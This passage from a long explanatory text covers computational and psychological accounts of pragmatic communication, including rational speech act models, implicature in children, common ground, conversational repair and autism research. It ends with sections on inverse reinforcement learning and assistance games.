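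Literal listener: L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) × [1 if u is true of s, otherwise 0]

Speaker: S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α × (log L₀(s | u) − C(u)))

Pragmatic listener: L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S₁(u | s)

The literal listener rules out any possibility that doesn't fit the words and otherwise keeps his prior, P(s). The speaker prefers words that would lead this listener to the right answer, but each choice of words carries a penalty, C(u), which might be higher for a long phrase. The number α measures how reliably she picks the best words, as b did for the choice between the two shops. The pragmatic listener then asks which s would have made the speaker likely to say what she said.

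Suppose a blue square, a blue circle and a green square are on a table, and the speaker can use one word to pick one out: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". Each object is equally likely to be the one the speaker means, all four words are equally easy to say, and α is 1. A literal listener who hears "blue" gives each of the blue objects a probability of 0.5.

With these settings, the speaker chooses each word in proportion to the probability the literal listener would then assign to the right object. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" would each give him a 0.5 chance of being right, so she is equally likely to use either. For the blue circle, "blue" would give him a 0.5 chance but "circle" would make him certain, so she says "circle" twice as often as "blue".

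| The speaker means | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" compares the entries in that column. He gives the blue square a probability of 1/2 divided by the sum of 1/2 and 1/3, which is 0.6, and gives the circle the remaining 0.4. "Blue" fits both objects equally well, but he favours the square because the speaker had a better word for the circle and didn't use it.

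The preference is mild because this speaker is careless and calls the circle "blue" a third of the time. If α were 4, she would do so only about 6% of the time, and a listener who heard "blue" would be 89% sure she meant the square. The prior matters as well. If the listener had thought beforehand that the circle was three times as likely as the square, he would still think it twice as likely after hearing "blue".

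Scontras and colleagues show that the speaker's formula includes three of Grice's four kinds of maxim. The speaker never uses a word that is false of the object (Quality), prefers words that fit fewer objects (Quantity), and avoids words that take more effort to produce (Manner). Relation has no counterpart in this version because the game fixes the topic in advance.

### How closely people match the model

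Frank and Goodman tested the model online with 745 people and sets of three simple objects like these. Some participants played the speaker and bet money on which word they would use. Others played the listener and bet on which object the speaker meant. To measure the prior, the researchers told a third group that the speaker had used an unfamiliar word and asked which object it probably referred to. The listeners' bets correlated with the model's predictions at 0.99.

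That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because Les Sikos and colleagues reexamined the game in 2021 and found that a model of a literal listener with the same measured priors matched people's choices just as well. Most of the displays required little or no reasoning about the speaker, so both models predicted nearly the same choices. People playing the speaker chose informative words, but those playing the listener seldom took advantage of this. The mazes had the same weakness as evidence for inverse planning.

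Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, used data from a game that required more reasoning. One face had only a moustache, one had glasses and a moustache, and one had a hat and glasses. A listener who hears "glasses" should favour the face with glasses and a moustache, because the speaker could have said "hat" for the face with the hat. The standard model reached a correlation of 0.98 with people's choices after one round of reasoning about the speaker, and many further rounds made the fit worse. But another version with a slightly different speaker reached 0.97 after five rounds, so the fit can't establish how many rounds of reasoning people go through.

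Goodman and Andreas Stuhlmüller found clearer evidence in 2013 that listeners consider a speaker's state of mind. In one of their stories, a woman has three letters and reports that some have cheques inside. If she had opened all three, people tended to conclude that not all of them contained cheques. If she had opened only two, they mostly didn't, since she couldn't have known what was in the third. A listener who always took "some" to mean "not all" would have drawn the same conclusion in both cases.

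### A ten-thousand-pound kettle

In the basic model, speakers never say anything false, but someone who complains that his new kettle cost ten thousand pounds is probably exaggerating. In 2014, Justine Kao and colleagues extended the model to such remarks by adding uncertainty about whether the speaker wants to convey the price, his feelings about it, or both.

In an example with invented numbers, one kettle in ten thousand costs £10,000 and the rest cost £50. Everyone who pays £10,000 is annoyed about the price, and so is one in ten of those who pay £50. Half of all speakers want to convey the price and half want to convey how they feel. Suppose a man is annoyed at paying £50 and wants to convey only his annoyance. If he said "fifty pounds", a literal listener would think it only 10% likely that he was annoyed. If he said "ten thousand pounds", the listener would be certain of it. He doesn't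 mind that the price would be wrong, so he exaggerates 91% of the time.

A pragmatic listener who hears "ten thousand pounds" can now infer either that the man bought an extraordinarily expensive kettle or that he is annoyed about an ordinary one. The second explanation is 99.8% likely because annoyed people with ordinary kettles are so much more common. If the listener assumed that every speaker wanted to convey the price, he would have to conclude that the kettle cost £10,000. Kao's team asked people to interpret remarks about the prices of kettles, watches and laptops, and their model's predictions correlated with the answers at about 0.97.

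### Where the alternatives come from

In all these models, the researchers listed in advance what the speaker could have said and what she could have meant. Nobody could write such lists for the stranded driver. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression alternatives* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) uses language models to generate the lists, then explicit rules to choose among the alternatives. It doesn't use the rational speech act model itself, but that model needs the same kind of lists.

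One of their programs interpreted roundabout wording. "Black Bart killed the sheriff" suggests an ordinary killing, while "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die" suggests an unusual one. Given a sentence and two possible events, one typical and one odd, the program asked a language model how people would normally describe each event. If the normal description of an event was simpler than the given sentence, the program ruled that event out. It chose the expected interpretation in about 80% of cases for both kinds of sentence. When the researchers asked the same language model directly, it almost always chose the typical event, even for roundabout sentences, where that was the wrong answer.

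A more ambitious program used a language model to identify which of Grice's maxims a speaker had broken, and then to suggest what she might have meant. This was more accurate than asking for the answer directly, mainly with two weaker language models and not with GPT-4o. The language model that the researchers checked against human judges was poor at identifying broken maxims and marked almost every one as broken, but people rated its suggested meanings about as natural as those the researchers had written. Leaving out the maxims made the program only somewhat less accurate. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest, cautiously, that an interpreter who readily thinks of plausible meanings may not need to check the maxims one by one, which would also fit Grice's remark that people often grasp an implicature intuitively. All the language models in the study were old by 2026, so newer ones may not share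 the weakness at judging maxims.

### From pointing to "some but not all"

Babies start communicating before they can talk. Most begin to point at around their first birthday, and Michael Tomasello and his colleagues argue that they soon do so to inform people as well as to request things. In a 2006 experiment by Ulf Liszkowski and others in this group, an adult used one of two objects and then lost track of both. When she looked around for what she needed, babies of 12 and 18 months pointed more often to the object she had been using than to the other, and they weren't asking to have it themselves. Captive apes also learn to point for people, but almost always to get something they want.

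Victoria Southgate and colleagues proposed in 2007 that babies often point to learn something from adults, such as what a thing is called. That could explain a lot of everyday pointing, but it less naturally explains why a baby would help an adult find something she had already been using.

Babies also respond to other people's pointing in a way that is consistent with Grice's distinction. In a 2005 study by Tanya Behne, Malinda Carpenter and Tomasello, an adult hid a toy, then pointed to the container it was in. Children as young as 14 months used the hint, but not when her finger pointed the same way while she was distracted and not trying to show them anything. She also looked at the child when she was communicating, so the babies may have relied on eye contact without working out what she intended.

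Children use similar information to learn words. In the early 1990s Dare Baldwin had an adult name a new toy while the child was busy with a different one. Children of about 18 months tended to check where the speaker was looking and link the word with that toy rather than the one they had been looking at themselves. In a 1994 study by Tomasello and Michelle Barton, gaze was less useful because the adult looked at several objects. She said she was going to find "the toma", frowned at the first objects she found and put them back, and was delighted with a later one. Two-year-olds learned "toma" as the name of that later object.

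Fried, Tomlin and colleagues (2022), in *Pragmatics in Language Grounding*, describe how reasoning about speakers can also help a child work out what a word means. A child who knows that one animal is a cat may assume that "dog" refers to something else. As in the game with the blue circle, a speaker who meant the cat could have said "cat".

Children often miss what a speaker implies by saying "some". Adults who hear that some of the apples are red usually conclude that some are not, because the speaker could have said "all". Anna Papafragou and Julien Musolino showed Greek-speaking five-year-olds and adults a scene in which all the horses in a group jumped over a fence. A puppet then said that some of the horses had jumped. Adults objected more than 90% of the time, and children only about 12%. In a 2001 study by Ira Noveck, most ten-year-olds still accepted statements such as "Some giraffes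 have long necks".

One explanation is that young children can reason about what a speaker didn't say but don't think of "all" when they hear "some". David Barner and colleagues tested this in 2011 with pictures of sleeping animals. Four-year-olds often accepted "Only some of the animals are sleeping" when all of them were, but they rejected "Only the cat and the cow are sleeping" if the dog was asleep too. They understood "only" and did well when the picture showed what the speaker had left out. Preschoolers also did well in a game by Alex Stiller, Goodman and Frank. When a puppet said his friend had glasses, they tended to choose a face with only glasses over one with glasses and a hat.

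In the same year, Napoleon Katsos and Dorothy Bishop suggested instead that children notice the problem but don't think it serious enough to call the speaker wrong. They let five- and six-year-olds reward a character with a small, a big or a huge strawberry. Children who had accepted "some" when "all" was true tended to give the middle-sized one. But tolerance can't explain why four-year-olds accept "only some" when all the animals are asleep, because that sentence is simply false. The younger children may fail to think of "all", while some of the older ones may think of it but be too polite or too relaxed to object.

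### Whether understanding speakers requires understanding minds

Children's ability to reason about false beliefs and their ability to work out what a speaker means don't develop at the same pace. Five-year-olds can usually predict where someone will look for an object that was moved while she was away, but many of them accept the statement that "some" horses jumped when all of them did. Two-year-olds fail the false-belief task but can learn a word by working out what an adult was looking for. Sperber and Wilson, in *Pragmatics, Modularity and Mind-reading*, nevertheless describe interpretation as "metapsychological through and through", meaning that it consists of attributing mental states to speakers.

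Some of the best-known evidence for this view comes from a 1993 study by Francesca Happé. She divided a small number of autistic people into those who failed false-belief tasks, those who passed only the standard ones, and those who also passed tasks about beliefs about beliefs. All three groups understood similes, but the first group had trouble with metaphors, and only the third did well with irony. The irony result makes sense if the listener has to work out what an ironic speaker thinks of the thought she appears to express. But Courtenay Norbury found in 2005 that children's knowledge of word meanings predicted their understanding of metaphors better than their theory-of-mind scores did. People with better language may do well on both kinds of test, which would produce a correlation even if neither ability depended on the other.

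Brain imaging gives more specific support. In 2012 Nicola Spotorno and colleagues had people read stories in which somebody praised an opera performance in the same words whether it had gone well or badly. Regions that respond to stories about beliefs, including the right temporo-parietal junction, were more active when the praise was ironic. In 2023 Miriam Hauptman and colleagues analyzed 74 studies and found that figurative and indirect language engages both these regions and the areas that process ordinary sentences. People evidently think about a speaker's mind when they hear irony, but the scans can't show that they would misunderstand it otherwise, or that they do the same with plainer remarks.

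Other studies suggest that the two abilities don't always go together. Mikhail Kissine and colleagues gave 15 autistic children, aged 7 to 12, a Mr Potato Head toy to dress. When an adult made a statement that amounted to a request to put something on the toy, the children did so. When someone said the same sentence about a picture, they correctly left the toy alone, so they weren't just reacting to certain words. Researchers nonetheless often describe autistic people as having a general difficulty with pragmatics. In a 2009 study by Judith Pijnacker and colleagues, autistic adults took "some" to mean "not all" about as often as other adults did.

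Francesca Bosco and colleagues reviewed research on children and patients in 2018 and concluded that theory of mind accounts for only part of the differences in how well people communicate. In 2024 Anna Babarczy and colleagues compared theory of mind and communicative ability in typical and atypical development and found that they could diverge. Paula Rubio-Fernández argues that much of conversation requires tracking a listener's attention, for example to choose between "this one" and "that one", and that tracking attention is less demanding than reasoning about beliefs.

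These results are a problem for the view that listeners need the ability that false-belief tasks measure. Grice's analysis doesn't obviously require that ability. The driver had to recognise that the passer-by wanted to help and thought the garage was open, but he didn't have to predict how she would act on a false belief. The philosopher Richard Moore has argued that even the nested intentions in Grice's analysis are less demanding than they appear, and that a young child can understand that someone is addressing her, and why, without representing a chain of thoughts about thoughts.

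Wilson and Sperber draw a different conclusion from the same mismatch. They find it hard to believe that two-year-olds who fail false-belief tasks could understand speakers with a general ability to read minds. They also point out that a person can reasonably do only a few things in most situations but could mean almost anything. They therefore propose that people have evolved a mechanism just for comprehension, within the one for understanding minds, and that children don't have to learn what communication is. If so, a child could do well at communication and badly on false-belief tasks, or the reverse. But this makes it harder to test the claim that comprehension is a kind of mindreading, since such a child no longer counts as evidence against it.

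Convention offers a simpler explanation of many everyday cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* illustrates implicature with "Could you close the door?", which listeners respond to by closing the door instead of answering "Yes". An adult who has heard "Could you" hundreds of times hardly needs to infer that a request follows. "Are you capable of closing the door?" means much the same thing literally, but it sounds like a real question or an insult. Grice expected most implicatures to survive a change of wording, so this difference suggests that people have learned "Could you" as a formula for making requests. Ernie Lepore and Matthew Stone argued in 2015 that such conventions explain far more of what speakers convey than Grice supposed.

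Conventions can't fully explain how listeners work out what a speaker means, because no convention connects a garage with being out of petrol, or a cancelled bus with the offer of a lift. Conventions also have to be established before people can rely on them. Fried and colleagues describe how people who work together may begin with long descriptions of the things they use and gradually settle on short names for them. A new colleague who hears one of those names for the first time has to work out what the speaker means, but can simply remember it the next week.

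## Shared knowledge, misunderstanding and repair in conversation

Common ground is the knowledge that people in a conversation believe they share. A colleague who uses a short name for a tool has to judge whether the listener knows it too, and people rely on common ground for much more than names. A host who tells a departing guest "It's upstairs" assumes that they both have his coat in mind. Her remark then becomes part of the common ground, so he can ask "Which room?" without saying what he is asking about.

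### Ann, Bob and the film at the Roxy

*Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (Clark and Marshall, 1981) showed that two people can know the same thing without its being common ground. In one example, Ann and Bob read together in the morning paper that *A Day at the Races* is showing at the Roxy that night, but the late edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*. Ann later asks Bob whether he has ever seen the film showing at the Roxy tonight. If only Ann has seen the correction, Bob will think of the wrong film.

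Suppose that Bob has also seen the correction, and Ann knows he has, but he does not know that she has seen it. He will still think she means *A Day at the Races*. Now suppose that Ann marked the correction in pencil and then watched, unnoticed, as Bob found her mark. Both then know the right film, and Bob knows that Ann knows it. But he thinks she believes he is still expecting *A Day at the Races*, so he may conclude that she means that film.

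Each fix to the story adds another layer of knowledge. Ann must know which film is on, know that Bob knows, know that Bob knows that she knows, and so on. Clark and Marshall describe a method for constructing a further story in which the latest layer isn't enough. If Ann had to check every layer, she would never finish, however fast she was. Yet people say things like "the film at the Roxy" in a second or two.

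Even if she stopped after four layers, since mistakes beyond that must be rare, there would be 30 separate statements for two people (2 + 4 + 8 + 16) and more than 11,000 for a dinner party of ten. The layers are also very hard to think about, and Clark and Marshall remark that people easily lose track of anything beyond the fourth.

They also cite studies in which at least half of twelve-year-olds couldn't describe a cartoon of someone thinking about another person's thoughts about him, although much younger children use phrases like "the dog" appropriately. This evidence is less convincing now, because six- and seven-year-olds can follow simple stories about beliefs about beliefs.

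A better argument concerns how Ann could find out that one of these layers holds. Her best evidence would be that she and Bob had read the correction side by side, and that one event supports all the layers at once. If they are sitting with a candle between them, each looking at it and at the other, Ann needs to assume only that Bob is paying attention and reasons as she does. She can then work out that he sees the candle, that he knows she sees it, and so on for as many layers as she likes. Because she could work out any layer from the same evidence, she doesn't need to work through them.

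Clark and Marshall adapted this solution from the philosopher David Lewis. Two people mutually know something if there is a basis, such as sitting together at the candle, that meets three conditions:

1. Both have reason to believe that the basis holds.
2. The basis indicates to each of them that both have reason to believe this.
3. The basis indicates to both of them the fact in question, here that there is a candle on the table.

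The basis can be something they have both seen or heard, or a community they both belong to.

| Basis | What Ann can say | What she has to assume about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| They are looking at a candle together | "that candle" | He is paying attention and is rational |
| She has said that she bought a candle | "the candle" | He also understood her and remembers |
| She has mentioned a candle, and everyone knows what candles are like | "the wick" | He also knows that candles have wicks |
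| They know that they both belong to Stanford University | "the library" | He knows what everybody there knows |

The weaker the evidence, the more Ann has to assume, and any of her assumptions could be wrong. For example, Bob may have been daydreaming when she mentioned the candle. The analysis replaces an impossible calculation with things people can learn and remember, such as who was in the room and what members of a community usually know. It describes what people could do and is not an experiment.

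### Learning how to talk to one partner

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, watched pairs of people build common ground from almost nothing. In each of eight pairs, a screen separated the two students, who had identical sets of twelve cards. The cards showed black tangram figures, many of which looked vaguely like people. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put hers in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked and played six rounds, with a new order each time.

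One director began by describing a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front. By the last round he called it "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and their turns fell from 3.7 per figure to about one. The pairs put only 2% of the cards in the wrong place. Many later studies have found the same pattern. *Coordinating beliefs in conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) describes a pair who went from 54 words and six turns for one figure to four words and two turns.

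The matchers helped to choose the names. When one director described a figure as somebody carrying something, the matcher asked if he meant the guy pointing to the left, and the director called it that himself in the next round. According to Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, a speaker presents a description and the listener has to accept it, if only by saying "okay" or moving on, before both can treat it as understood. The share of cards that took a single description and a simple acceptance rose from 18% in the first round to 84% in the last. Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer had found in the 1960s that speakers shortened their descriptions only if their listeners could talk back.

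Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also tried to show that directors were relying on earlier agreements and not just on how many cards were left. Descriptions shrank by 4.6 words with each card placed in the first round, but by only 0.4 words in the sixth. They argue that the rate would have stayed the same if directors had only been distinguishing each card from the others left. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because descriptions in the sixth round averaged eight words and so couldn't have shrunk by 4.6 words eleven times.

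The pairs may also have learned names for the figures without learning anything about each other. Testing this requires changing partners, and experiments that did so show that people do learn something about a particular partner. In a 1996 study by Susan Brennan and Clark, people who had needed to tell several shoes apart often kept saying "loafer" when only one shoe was left and "shoe" would have been enough. They were more likely to return to "shoe" with a new partner. In 2003, Charles Metzing and Brennan found that listeners were slow to find an object when a familiar speaker switched to a new name for it, but not when a new speaker used that same name.

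William Horton and Richard Gerrig have argued that ordinary memory may let speakers adapt to a partner without a detailed record of what she knows, since seeing her can bring to mind the words used with her. Melissa Duff and colleagues reported in 2006 that patients with severe amnesia shortened their descriptions much as other people did, despite having little memory of earlier conversations. Their partners had normal memories and may have helped, but the result suggests that people can benefit from what they have established together without recalling it.

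### Reaching for the hidden candle

People who can keep track of common ground don't always use it. Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, tracked people's eyes as they followed a director's instructions to move objects around a set of pigeonholes. Some of the pigeonholes had backs, so the director couldn't see into them. If only the listener can see the smallest of three candles, the director must mean the middle-sized one when he asks for the small candle. Yet listeners looked at objects the director couldn't see as if he might mean them, and sometimes reached for one before correcting themselves.

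In a 2003 experiment by Boaz Keysar, Shuhong Lin and Dale Barr, participants hid a roll of tape in a bag, knowing that the director, who gave them instructions, had no idea what was in it. When he told them to move the tape, meaning a cassette that they could both see, 71% tried to move the bag at least once. These adults would easily have passed a false-belief test, such as predicting where Sally will look for her chocolate. *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?* gives the example of Prue Leith, a judge on a British baking competition, who was abroad in 2017, forgot the time difference and congratulated the winner on Twitter hours before the final was broadcast.

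Keysar and his colleagues concluded that listeners first interpret words from their own point of view and only later use common ground to correct mistakes. Other researchers soon found signs that listeners use common ground earlier. In 2002 Aparna Nadig and Julie Sedivy had an adult ask five- and six-year-olds for "the glass" when there were two glasses. If one was hidden from the adult, the children quickly settled on the one she could see. Joy Hanna and colleagues found in 2003 that adults favoured shared objects from the earliest moments, although hidden ones still distracted them. In these studies the two objects fitted the words equally well, whereas Keysar's hidden candle fitted "small" better than the one the director meant. A listener may use the speaker's point of view at once and still have trouble ignoring a better match.

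*Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real time language comprehension* (Barr, 2025) describes a more recent proposal along these lines by Daphna Heller and colleagues, in which listeners combine their own perspective with the speaker's and weight each according to the situation. Barr objects that common ground seems to have little effect on how people recognise words. In 2008 he found that listeners looked towards shared objects before the speaker named anything. But an object with a similar name, such as a buckle when the speaker said "bucket", distracted them about as much when it was hidden from the speaker as when it was shared.

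It is also unclear how well the task measures thinking about minds. A listener could do well by ignoring every pigeonhole with a back, without thinking about what the director knows. Rubio-Fernández (2016) tested this with a new version of the task and found that selective attention alone was enough for the best possible performance on the usual measures. But other measures, which depended on how participants interpreted the director's words, showed that they did think about what he knew.

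Attention can't explain all the errors either. Legg, Olivier and colleagues (2017) found in *Error rate on the director's task* that people made more mistakes when they had to consider the director's view than when they only had to follow a rule about which objects to leave alone. Working out how an object looked to him caused no more mistakes than working out whether he could see it. Considering someone else's view while following instructions seems in itself to make mistakes more likely, even when the view is easy to work out.

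### How people catch misunderstandings

Repair is how people find and correct misunderstandings in conversation. In ordinary conversation, a listener who reaches for the wrong candle soon hears "No, the other one." Speakers do much of the repair themselves before anyone else can, as when someone says "this year, I mean this quarter". The directors in the card game corrected themselves 85 times in the first round and 6 times in the last.

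When a listener notices the trouble first, she usually signals it and leaves the speaker to fix it. The review *Repair* calls this "other-initiated self-repair". A matcher might say "um" doubtfully, repeat part of a description as a question ("Putting a shoe on?"), or stay silent where the director expected an answer. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs observed that matchers generally said what was bothering them if they could, which saved the director from guessing what to explain.

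The form of the signal depends on what has gone wrong. Clark and Krych (2004) distinguish levels at which communication can fail, starting with getting the listener's attention and having her identify the words. If the host misses the guest's question about the bus, she can say "Sorry?" If she misses one word, she can ask "A bus after when?" so that he knows which word to repeat. If she hears everything but doesn't know which bus he means, she can ask "The one into town?"

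Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, compared informal conversations in twelve languages from eight families and found the same basic system of repair in all of them. Listeners signalled trouble once every 1.4 minutes on average. They made an open request such as "Huh?", asked about one part of the remark ("Who?"), or offered an interpretation for the speaker to confirm ("The one into town?"), and they tended to choose the most specific of these they could. "Huh?" also sounds similar across unrelated languages. These similarities are unlikely to be an accident, because the languages included a sign language and came from very different societies, though twelve is a tiny share of the several thousand in use.

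### When to ask and when to guess

Repair has a price, because a question takes time and may annoy the person who has to answer it. If *p* is the probability that the listener's best guess is right, her expected loss from guessing is:

(1 − *p*) × cost of a wrong guess

A host who is unsure what her guest wants should ask him if guessing would be worse, on average, than asking. Suppose that a wrong guess would be 10 times as bad as asking. If she is 70% sure that he wants to get home, guessing is on average three times as bad as asking, so she should ask. If she is 95% sure, guessing is on average only half as bad, so she should just offer him a lift. The two options are equally good when she is 90% sure.

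| Cost of a wrong guess, if a question costs 1 | Ask if less sure than |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 99% |

The break-even point explains why people guess freely about candles, where a mistake takes a second to correct, and why pilots repeat instructions back to air traffic controllers even when they are almost certain they heard them correctly.

The calculation assumes the answer will remove the host's uncertainty. If she would still be wrong one time in ten after asking, her expected loss from asking is 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, which is still less than the expected loss of 3 from not asking. The calculation also assumes the answer could change what she does. If she would offer a lift whatever the guest said, asking is a waste of time, however unsure she is.

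Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs propose that people in conversation try to minimise their combined effort, not just their own. In an invented example, "Huh?" takes the listener 0.2 units of effort and the speaker 1.3, because he has to repeat everything, for a total of 1.5. Offering an interpretation takes the listener 0.5. If she is right, saying "yes" takes the speaker 0.1, and if she is wrong, explaining himself takes 1.3. When she is 70% sure, the expected total is 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1.3, or 0.96, so offering an interpretation takes the pair less effort than "Huh?". When she is less than 25% sure, "Huh?" takes less. This fits the preference for specific questions that Dingemanse and colleagues found.

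None of this helps an overconfident listener. If the host feels 95% sure but is right only 70% of the time, she won't ask, and she will be wrong six times as often as she expects. Speakers can be overconfident too. Keysar and Anne Henly found in 2002 that people who read ambiguous sentences aloud overestimated how often their listeners had understood them.

### When two people's models differ

Misplaced confidence is most likely when someone relies on experience of people unlike the person she is talking to. In 2012 the autistic sociologist Damian Milton argued that this often happens between autistic and non-autistic people. Each finds the other hard to read, but because most people aren't autistic, people blame the autistic person for the failure. He called this mutual difficulty the "double empathy problem".

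Milton was arguing against the claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith had suggested this in 1985, after 16 of 20 autistic children failed the Sally and Anne task while 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome passed. Baron-Cohen later called the difficulty "mindblindness". But four of the autistic children did pass, and in 1995 Francesca Happé found that autistic children tended to pass once their language was well beyond a typical four-year-old's. Non-autistic deaf children from hearing families often fail such tasks too.

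Defenders of the older view can reply that autistic adults pass false-belief tests by deliberate reasoning and don't keep track of beliefs spontaneously. In 2009 Atsushi Senju and colleagues reported that adults with Asperger's syndrome answered false-belief questions correctly but didn't look ahead to where a mistaken person would reach. The study used a version of a film test that has since proved unreliable with toddlers, so the result needs to be replicated before it counts as strong evidence.

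There is better evidence that misreading goes both ways. *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which non-autistic people had trouble identifying autistic people's facial expressions and states of mind, and overestimated how self-centred autistic people were. If misunderstandings come from differences between the two groups, autistic people should understand one another well, and conversations between the groups should go less well.

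Catherine Crompton and colleagues first tested this in 2020 with a version of the game of telephone, in which one person heard a story and retold it to a second, who retold it to a third, and so on. According to *Investigating Markers of Rapport in Autistic and Nonautistic Interactions*, 72 adults took part, with 24 each in all-autistic, all-non-autistic and mixed chains. The autistic and non-autistic chains retained details equally well, but the mixed chains lost them faster. People also reported better rapport with partners from their own group. However, each chain had eight people, so there were only three chains of each kind, and one person who forgot half the story would have affected everyone later in the chain.

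The 2025 study was much larger, with 311 adults in chains of six at three sites in Britain and the United States. The researchers registered their predictions and methods in advance. Each chain passed on a fictional story and a factual one. The researchers assigned two thirds of the participants to chains whose members knew whether the others were autistic.

This time, Crompton and colleagues found no significant difference in how much information mixed, autistic and non-autistic chains passed on. The results for the fictional story were about 8 times as probable if the kind of chain made no difference as if it did, and those for the factual story were 125 times as probable. Autistic chains lost details of the fictional story slightly faster than non-autistic ones, contrary to Milton's proposal. However, nobody had predicted this effect, and it only just reached significance (*p* = 0.042)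 and did not appear with the factual story.

The rapport scores, out of 500, didn't match the prediction either. People telling the story gave scores about 36 points lower in mixed chains than in non-autistic ones, but their scores were also 33 points lower in autistic chains. Listeners gave scores 22 points lower in mixed chains and 21 points lower in autistic ones, and only the first difference was significant. Knowing who was autistic raised listeners' scores by about 20 points, while a similar rise among tellers narrowly missed significance. According to the paper's discussion, autistic people particularly enjoyed talking to other autistic people, but the reported averages hardly differ between autistic and mixed chains.

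Crompton and colleagues suggest that the more varied sample may have hidden the effect of matching, since people also differed in age, gender and ethnicity. Some autistic participants may also have worked hard to fit in with non-autistic partners. Either could be true, but the simplest explanation is that the 2020 difference was due to chance or to something particular to that study. The new result also doesn't support the older claim that autistic people have a general inability to take account of what a listener needs. If they did, their chains should have done clearly worse on both stories.

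Retelling a story is also a weak test of Milton's proposal, because the speaker doesn't have to work out what the listener wants, and the listener has little reason to guess at an unstated meaning or ask about one. Mixed pairs might still misunderstand each other more often in an argument, a job interview or a conversation full of hints. All the participants in the 2025 study could speak, and their average IQ was high, so the results may not apply to autistic people who don't speak or who have an intellectual disability.

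## How artificial systems learn about people's aims and beliefs

Children learn about people from their actions and their speech, usually both at once. Engineers can train a machine on either alone. Some systems have learned only from people's choices and movements. Language models start with text, although developers now train many of them on images as well.

### Recovering a reward from choices

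In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies a reward, a number for how good each outcome is, and the machine learns by trial and error to get as much reward as it can. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed the problem with inverse reinforcement learning, in which the machine starts with a record of someone's behaviour and looks for a reward that would make that behaviour the best available. Inverse planning uses the same logic, but psychologists wanted to explain how people judge one another, whereas engineers wanted a reward that a machine could then pursue. Inverse reinforcement learning is useful for tasks such as driving, because recording good drivers is easier than writing down everything that makes for good driving.

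Ng and Russell saw that any behaviour fits many different rewards. If every outcome is worth zero, for example, no action is better than any other, so anything the driver does is optimal. They therefore preferred rewards under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. Later methods often used the softer rule from the two-shop example, in which people are more likely, but not certain, to choose the better option. Either way, the machine has to assume that people tend to choose well.

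Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed how much depends on that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They divided any explanation of behaviour into a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns a person's wants into actions. An observer sees only the actions. Take the coffee lover who walks to the far shop 73% of the time. At least three explanations fit her perfectly:

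| What the trips are worth to her | How she chooses | Chance of going far | How to help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee 3, tea 2 | Leans towards the better option (b = 1) | 0.73 | Bring coffee |
| Coffee −3, tea −2 | Leans towards the worse option (b = −1) | 0.73 | Keep her away from coffee |
| Nothing either way | Has a habit that sends her far 73% of the time | 0.73 | Nothing to do |

Watching her for another year wouldn't help, because all three explanations predict every trip equally well. Asking her wouldn't help either, because her answer is one more piece of behaviour, and somebody who reliably picks the worst option would also give the worst answer.

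Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a general preference for simplicity can't be relied on to pick out the reasonable explanation, and may count against it. The second explanation is hardly longer than the first, since it only adds some minus signs. The explanation her friends would give is probably longer than any of the three: she likes coffee, but she overestimates the walk when she is tired and forgets that the shop shuts early on Mondays.

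People learn what their neighbours want because they already have some idea of what people tend to want and what mistakes they tend to make. A machine could use the same assumptions, but it can't learn them from behaviour alone. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to make a network learn simulated people's biases along with their rewards. They had to either assume that the people were nearly rational or supply the true rewards for some of the tasks. The same problem arises when a drunken guest asks for his car keys, because his request fits a considered wish to drive home and bad judgement equally well.

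### Leaving the machine uncertain

A machine can take its uncertainty about a person's reward into account when it acts, instead of settling on one reward. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues described what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a machine both score points according to the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine therefore gains by watching the person and asking questions, and the person gains by acting in ways the machine can easily interpret, even if they are a little slower.

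Suppose a machine is deciding whether to order a taxi for a guest. It estimates a 70% chance that he wants one, which would make the taxi worth 4 units to him, and a 30% chance that he doesn't, which would leave him 6 units worse off. Ordering at once is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine proposes the taxi and lets him refuse, it avoids the loss, and the average rises to 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. If the machine were certain he wanted a taxi, letting him refuse would not raise the expected value.

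This assumes that the guest knows what is good for him. If he gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, letting him decide is worth 2.8 − 4.6*e*, and the machine does better by ordering the taxi itself once *e* exceeds about 39%. How much it should defer to him depends on how rational he is, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it can't infer this from his behaviour.

Assistance games are also hard to solve when a person could have very many aims. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in the computer game Minecraft without telling it which house they had in mind. With its help, people needed fewer actions of their own to finish. But a person building a house gives the assistant steady evidence about a fixed aim, which a dinner guest does not.

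### A network that predicted other agents

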